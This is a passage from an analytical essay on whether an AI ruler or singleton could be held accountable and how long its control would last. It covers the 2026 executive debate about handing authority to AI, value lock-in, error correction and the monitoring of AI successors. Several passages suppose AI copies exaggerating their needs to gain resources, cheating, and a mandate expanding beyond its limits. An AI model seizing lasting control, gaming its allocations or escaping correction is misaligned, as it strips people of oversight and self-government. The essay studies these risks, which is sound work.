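- **Subsidiarity:** It does only what lower levels of government can't do well.
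- **Resilience:** Everything else can keep working if it fails.

Rost concludes that accountability and corrigibility depend on technical progress, while the other four fail for deeper reasons. Better institutions might fix two of those. Independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the AI's mandate, and several AIs could check each other so that one failure wouldn't be catastrophic. Legitimacy and non-domination would need new political theory, because people can't assess reasons they can't follow, and a right to overrule the AI means little if they can't use it.

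Several of these safeguards could also fail together. Suppose a court, a parliament and an auditor each miss 20 per cent of a ruler's abuses. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8 per cent of abuses (0.2³) escape all three. But if all three miss the same abuses because nobody can understand what the AI is doing, 20 per cent escape.

Rost also explains how a limited mandate might grow, which is a problem for the minimal enforcer. Bostrom is right that an AI need not want more power, but legislatures might still give it new tasks because it had done the old ones well, or retroactively approve actions it took in a crisis. The boundaries of its job may also be vague. An AI inspecting factories for chemical weapons would notice illegal dumping, and it would seem wasteful not to let the AI act on this.

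One objection is that such an AI was bound to fail criteria taken from democratic theory. Rost answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same criteria, with central banks doing fairly well on accountability, which shows that the test can be passed. But Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when it stops the usual safeguards from working, so part of the conclusion follows from the definition. It is still unknown how large a gap would stop them from working.

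People can sometimes judge an AI ruler by its results. If they controlled the air monitors and hospital records, they could see whether pollution had fallen without understanding how the AI set a pollution tax. Rost suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can assess outcomes. Outcomes would be harder to assess for a weapons ban, since there could be ten years of peace even if someone had a secret stockpile.

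### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about how much authority people should hand over to AI. The Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to driverless cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive much less once the cars are clearly safer.

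Mills also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but that in many cases they should stay in charge even if they decided less well. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, opposed any "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) adds that Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

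Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

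Amodei also accused rival executives of using slogans about human control without changing what they were building. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed.

Amodei, Wang and Altman have all publicly opposed letting AI govern society. Amodei's distinction between doing tasks and governing is clear enough for a driverless car, but some tasks are also acts of government. For example, an AI that set a tax on smoke would also be deciding which households could afford to burn wood.

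## Would its control last?

People would have less to fear from handing authority to an AI if they could take it back, or if the AI's rule were likely to end on its own. Most past regimes fell within a few centuries, but a dominant actor would have no rivals to overthrow it, and an AI ruler would not age. Some researchers think such a regime could last for millions of years, while others expect it to decay from within.

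Even a small yearly risk adds up over such periods. A regime with a 0.5 per cent chance of ending each year has an even chance of lasting about 138 years. For the same chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk would have to be about seven in ten million.

### Does power without rivals decay?

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Robin Hanson suggests that a world government might decay as large computer programs do. Programmers keep adding features and adapting a program to new machines, so parts that once worked separately come to depend on each other, and further changes get harder. Reorganising the code helps for a while, but the owners usually end up starting again from scratch. Laws become tangled similarly, though rulers such as the Roman emperor Justinian have sometimes simplified them.

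Hanson also cites research finding that older firms are no more likely to die than young ones but grow more slowly. These firms had competitors, so competition evidently didn't keep each of them vigorous, but it helped the industry as a whole because newer firms could take over from those that had slowed down. A world government would have no rival to take over from it. Hanson thinks competition at the largest scale is the only cure for rot that has worked reliably so far, but he leaves open whether a very simple world government, with few connections between its parts, could avoid the problem.

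Bostrom recognises that a bad singleton would also have no neighbours whose technology it could adopt, or whose success might inspire its people to reform it or revolt.

The best statistical evidence on decay comes from *The vulnerability of aging states*, a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues. It covered 324 premodern states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. A state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, and some states lasted for millennia. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years.

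Two centuries is much longer than any ruler's career, so ageing rulers probably don't explain the pattern. The researchers think droughts and other shocks often bring down a state only if it is already fragile. But many of these states had neighbours who could conquer them, and the study can't show how long they would have lasted without them. The University of Exeter adds that some societies survived their crises by reinventing themselves, though a ruler who wanted to keep everything the same might not count that as survival.

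In *A Brief Chat on World Government*, a conversation between two members of a discussion group, one of them argues that an organisation without rivals deteriorates until it can only just survive, then collapses when two crises strike at once. It might still last a long time. If two independent kinds of crisis each strike in one year out of 50, they coincide about once in 2,500 years.

The other member replies that rivals aren't the only source of pressure, since hunger and weather also kept bands of hunter-gatherers working well. A commenter adds that domestic politics, not foreign competition, keeps the American government stable. The reply is that if the United States had no foreign rivals, its states would have less reason to stay together.

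### How much depends on people growing old?

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that a regime could avoid decay. "Lock-in" means institutions or values persist for a very long time because nothing can dislodge them. The paper argues that past regimes failed for reasons that AI could remove, including foreign intervention, rebellion, and the ageing and death of leaders.

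Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues also cite, found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right if most dictators lose power before old age matters, while the few regimes that outlive their founders change course under new leaders.

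Caplan also thinks Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. An ageless Soviet leadership could still have seen this, but a world government would have no freer countries to compare itself with.

Immortal officials might still damage the institutions they worked for, as Stalin's ministers did when they put their own industries first. Those loyalties came from the ministers' jobs rather than their age. Age matters even less in software, which becomes tangled because of the changes made to it.

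### Could a ruler preserve its aims exactly?

To make its control permanent, a regime has to preserve a record of its aims, keep its AI systems acting on them, and stop anyone else from interfering.

The first is the easiest. A computer can store several copies of a file and repair damaged ones by majority vote. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being damaged in a year, independently of the others, and the ruler repairs any damaged copies once a year.

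| Copies | Chance that most are damaged in one year | Chance that this happens within a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | Almost certain |
| 9 | 1 in 80 million | 1.2 per cent |
| 15 | 1 in 1.7 trillion | Less than 1 in a million |

A fire could destroy every copy in one building, so the ruler would also need to store copies far apart. The file could contain a whole artificial mind, which could answer questions that a written constitution does not address.

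In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to the philosopher William MacAskill, Hanson objects that immortality doesn't guarantee stable values. He points out that cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values change greatly, and that software degrades even though it is also immortal.

But software rots because people keep changing it. An untouched copy of a program from 1990 is still identical to the original, although it may not run on any modern machine. Error correction therefore answers Hanson's point about preserving aims, but not his point about adapting them to a changing world.

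### Would its machines stay loyal?

The second part of the case depends on AI systems reliably pursuing the aims they are given, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant actor would find this easier, because it would need only roughly human-level AI and could spend years testing each design without falling behind anyone. If the actor failed, they expect that AI systems with other aims would probably end up in charge, so people would not necessarily regain power.

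Loyal systems' values could also change as they learned. People seem to store their values as habits and intuitions, which new experiences can alter, and AI might be similar. Assadi suggests resetting AI systems to an earlier state if their goals drift. As with the copies that learned to cheat, this would also erase useful experience.

For long jobs that need this experience, such as building a power station, *AGI and Lock-in* proposes that experienced copies do the work while less experienced ones check it. The checkers wouldn't have to understand every decision, as long as they could prevent disasters.

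Finnveden and colleagues are less certain of this part of their argument than of the other two. They know of no convincing reason why total stability would be impossible, but they can't rule out every source of drift. They argue that a very stable regime is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one.

### Could anything interfere from outside?

The third part is about threats from people, nature and other civilisations. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour. At that price, having an AI watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. Doing this for 8 billion people would have cost $700 trillion, around seven times the world's annual output. A hundredfold fall in price would reduce the bill to $7 trillion. Finnveden and colleagues report that computing has become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade.

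They doubt that a regime would need to watch everyone this closely. It might only have to stop people from building very destructive weapons or leaving for space. They worry most about hacking, because a single attack might do more damage if one system controls everything.

Natural disasters seem less of a threat. By one estimate, the chance that they destroy human civilisation is about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that rate stayed constant, the chance over a million years would be about 63 per cent. But the largest disasters do most of their harm by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight and kills crops. Machines with nuclear power or a few years of stored energy could last until the air cleared.

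### Can selection start again inside?

Even a regime that nobody could attack might change if some of its parts multiplied faster than others. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* imagines an AI that wants to make paper clips and is eventually displaced by a rival that doesn't waste effort on them. The rival becomes the only AI, then splits into competitors. The essay compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point, because the slightest disturbance will eventually knock the pencil over.

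A pencil balanced on its point falls because nothing pushes it back up when it starts to tilt. A dominant actor that kept comparing its machines with a stored original could correct each small disturbance before it grew.

The dispute resumed in April 2026 with *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post by lumpenspace on the forum LessWrong. The post argues that competition favours AI systems that value intelligence itself over those with a narrow goal like making paper clips. Defeating its rivals would not free a singleton from this pressure, because it would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and anticipate threats it didn't fully understand.

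In the discussion that followed, a commenter suggested that becoming a singleton may not be very hard, since the largest organisations have controlled a growing share of the world's resources, and that a stable singleton might exist before anyone settled space. Lumpenspace granted that this was possible but replied that Rome and the British Empire had each dominated a smaller world without escaping selection. When the British Empire weakened, its former parts kept competing.

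Those empires are weak evidence about an AI singleton because they had foreign rivals and depended on human officials who could change sides. Lumpenspace's point about hard problems is stronger, but a ruler can need great intelligence to stay in control without coming to value intelligence for its own sake. Selection would change its aims only if versions of it with other aims grew at its expense, and with a single ruler, that competition would have to happen among its parts.

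Suppose one in a million of the ruler's copies tends to exaggerate its needs and so gets enough resources to multiply 1 per cent faster each month than the rest. After about 116 years, half of all copies would have this habit. If the ruler replaced every copy with the original each January, the habit's share would grow by at most about 13 per cent before each reset.

Replacing the copies wouldn't help if the habit of exaggerating survived elsewhere, such as in the notes they left for their successors or the formula that set their budgets. The ruler would have to check those too. It could also change what it rewarded, as Bostrom proposed, so that copies gained nothing by exaggerating.

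Selection might also favour AIs that accept any powerful successor, whatever its values. They can skip the checks that an AI has to make on each new design if it wants its successors to share its values. Shulman's patient Eudaimonians could put off happiness until they had won, but they would have to make these checks all along, because a successor that had lost their values would have no reason to return to them.

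Being careless about how closely its successors resemble it helps an AI compete only up to a point, because an AI whose successors are nothing like it has not really multiplied. Competition would therefore favour some care, but less than the maximum. This could slowly change the values of all the rivals.

A singleton could be more careful, because no rival would overtake it if it slowed down. Suppose it has two design bureaus, one that checks its work and delivers a new model every two years, and one that skips the checks and delivers a model every year. If the singleton funds whichever bureau improves its models faster, it will end up with the careless one. It could instead refuse to use unchecked models and accept slower progress.

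### When the ruler's own judgement changes

A ruler can reverse a change only if it recognises the change as a mistake. If a ministry starts hiding pollution, a ruler that still cares about clean air will want to stop it. But if the ruler itself stops caring about clean air, inspectors who are loyal to it will stop looking for pollution.

This could happen gradually. Suppose each version of the ruler approves a successor only if their values differ by at most one unit on some scale. After 100 successions, the values could have moved 100 units if every change went in the same direction, or typically about 10 if the directions were random. Comparing each successor with the original instead would keep the total difference to at most one unit.

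However, the original may be unable to judge a new situation. A ruler told to protect every citizen might have to decide whether a computer copy of a citizen's mind is also a citizen. Its instructions wouldn't settle the question if the people who wrote them had never considered it, and any answer could be a faithful interpretation or the start of drift.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests waking several copies of the original mind, giving each the relevant facts in a different order, and having them compare their conclusions. If the order affected their answers, the ruler would know that its values didn't settle the matter. But if every copy found the same bad argument convincing, the test wouldn't reveal the error.

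Participants in the LessWrong debate disagreed about how often a new understanding of the world changes someone's goals. One said that physics students don't usually change their tastes in art after learning quantum mechanics. Another replied that losing faith in God can change a person's goals a great deal. These examples suggest that the risk depends on how closely a value is tied to a particular belief. A ban on nuclear weapons would probably survive most discoveries, but an order to obey God's will might not survive if the ruler became an atheist.

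### A ruler that works too well

Hanson has also come to worry that control might not decay. He invented futarchy, a proposed form of government in which people choose goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he imagines a world futarchy whose goal is to preserve itself for as long as possible while keeping its residents happy. It might be very good at preventing rivals, even as cultural changes led people to have fewer and fewer children until they died out.

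In this case, neither the ruler's aims nor its competence would have declined. Hanson argues in *Dangers of Competent Governance* that weak government may have helped societies adapt in the past because it left more room for competition between cultures. Stronger government could make a society with harmful goals fail sooner, or help one with better goals recover. Several societies could try different approaches, and the successful ones would survive, but a world government would get only one attempt.

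### Settling space

A ruler that stayed on Earth could not last forever, though machines might last longer than animals. The Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years and may swallow it in seven to eight billion.

Expanding beyond Earth would make the ruler harder to overthrow, but it would also make its subjects harder to supervise. If a colony 100 light years away rebelled, the news would take a century to reach Earth, and a fleet would need at least another century to arrive. If the rebels' economy had room to grow by 3 per cent a year, it would be more than 350 times as large when the fleet got there.

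Hanson fears that a central government would forbid settlement to avoid this. A ban would keep everyone within the government's reach, but the government would have to enforce it for as long as anyone could build a starship. Even one group that escaped could start the race in Hanson's model of colonisation.

Finnveden and colleagues think a regime could expand without losing control if every colony started with the same stable values. It might instead settle only a few nearby stars, where messages would take just a few years to arrive. Colonies that developed different methods could resolve disputes using rules they had all started with.

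This plan depends on the machines staying loyal without supervision from home. The temptation to cut corners might also be greatest at the frontier, because careless colonists could multiply quickly in unclaimed star systems without taking resources from anyone else. New surroundings would make it harder to test in advance how the colonists' successors would behave.

Other civilisations would be beyond the ruler's control from the start. If Earth's civilisation spreads far enough, Hanson expects it to meet expanding aliens in roughly a billion years. If attacking a settled star system was much harder than defending it, each side might keep what it had. Otherwise, the ruler would have to compete again. This problem could recur whenever two civilisations met, a point Assadi credits to Finnveden.

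Meeting outsiders a billion years from now would not stop a regime from lasting millions of years. That threat might even disappear eventually. About 150 billion years from now, the expansion of the universe will leave only a few dozen nearby galaxies within reach of each other, and a ruler that controlled all of them would never meet an outsider again.

### Stability or correction?

*AGI and Lock-in* describes a regime so cautious that it stops all philosophical thinking that might change its values, and even halts technological progress to avoid new dilemmas. This might work for a long time on Earth, but the regime would have to develop space travel before halting progress.

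It would also keep any mistakes it started with. Suppose a ruler considers 100 changes to its rules, of which 20 would correct a mistake and 80 would do harm. Under a strict test, it approves 10 per cent of the good changes and 1 per cent of the bad ones. Under a looser test, it approves 90 per cent of the good changes and 20 per cent of the bad ones.

| | Good changes approved | Bad changes approved | Net gain if a bad change costs 1 | Net gain if a bad change costs 2 |
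|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict test | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Looser test | 18 | 16 | 2 | −14 |

If each good change is worth 1, the looser test is better when each bad change does 1 unit of harm, but far worse when each does 2. A bad change that also weakened the test could do much more than 2 units of harm, because it would let other bad changes through.

A ruler that could experiment would have an easier choice. It could try a new rule in one region, compare the results with those elsewhere, and reverse the rule if it failed. But it would find only the mistakes it could recognise. If it didn't count illness as a harm and fewer people fell ill in the test region, it wouldn't see that as a reason to adopt the rule elsewhere.

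Finnveden and colleagues suggest making a regime resistant to every source of change except a few that it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. People could then correct the ruler even if the ruler saw nothing wrong. But the regime would have to guard the voting system as carefully as it would otherwise have guarded its values, since anyone who could rig the votes could change everything else.
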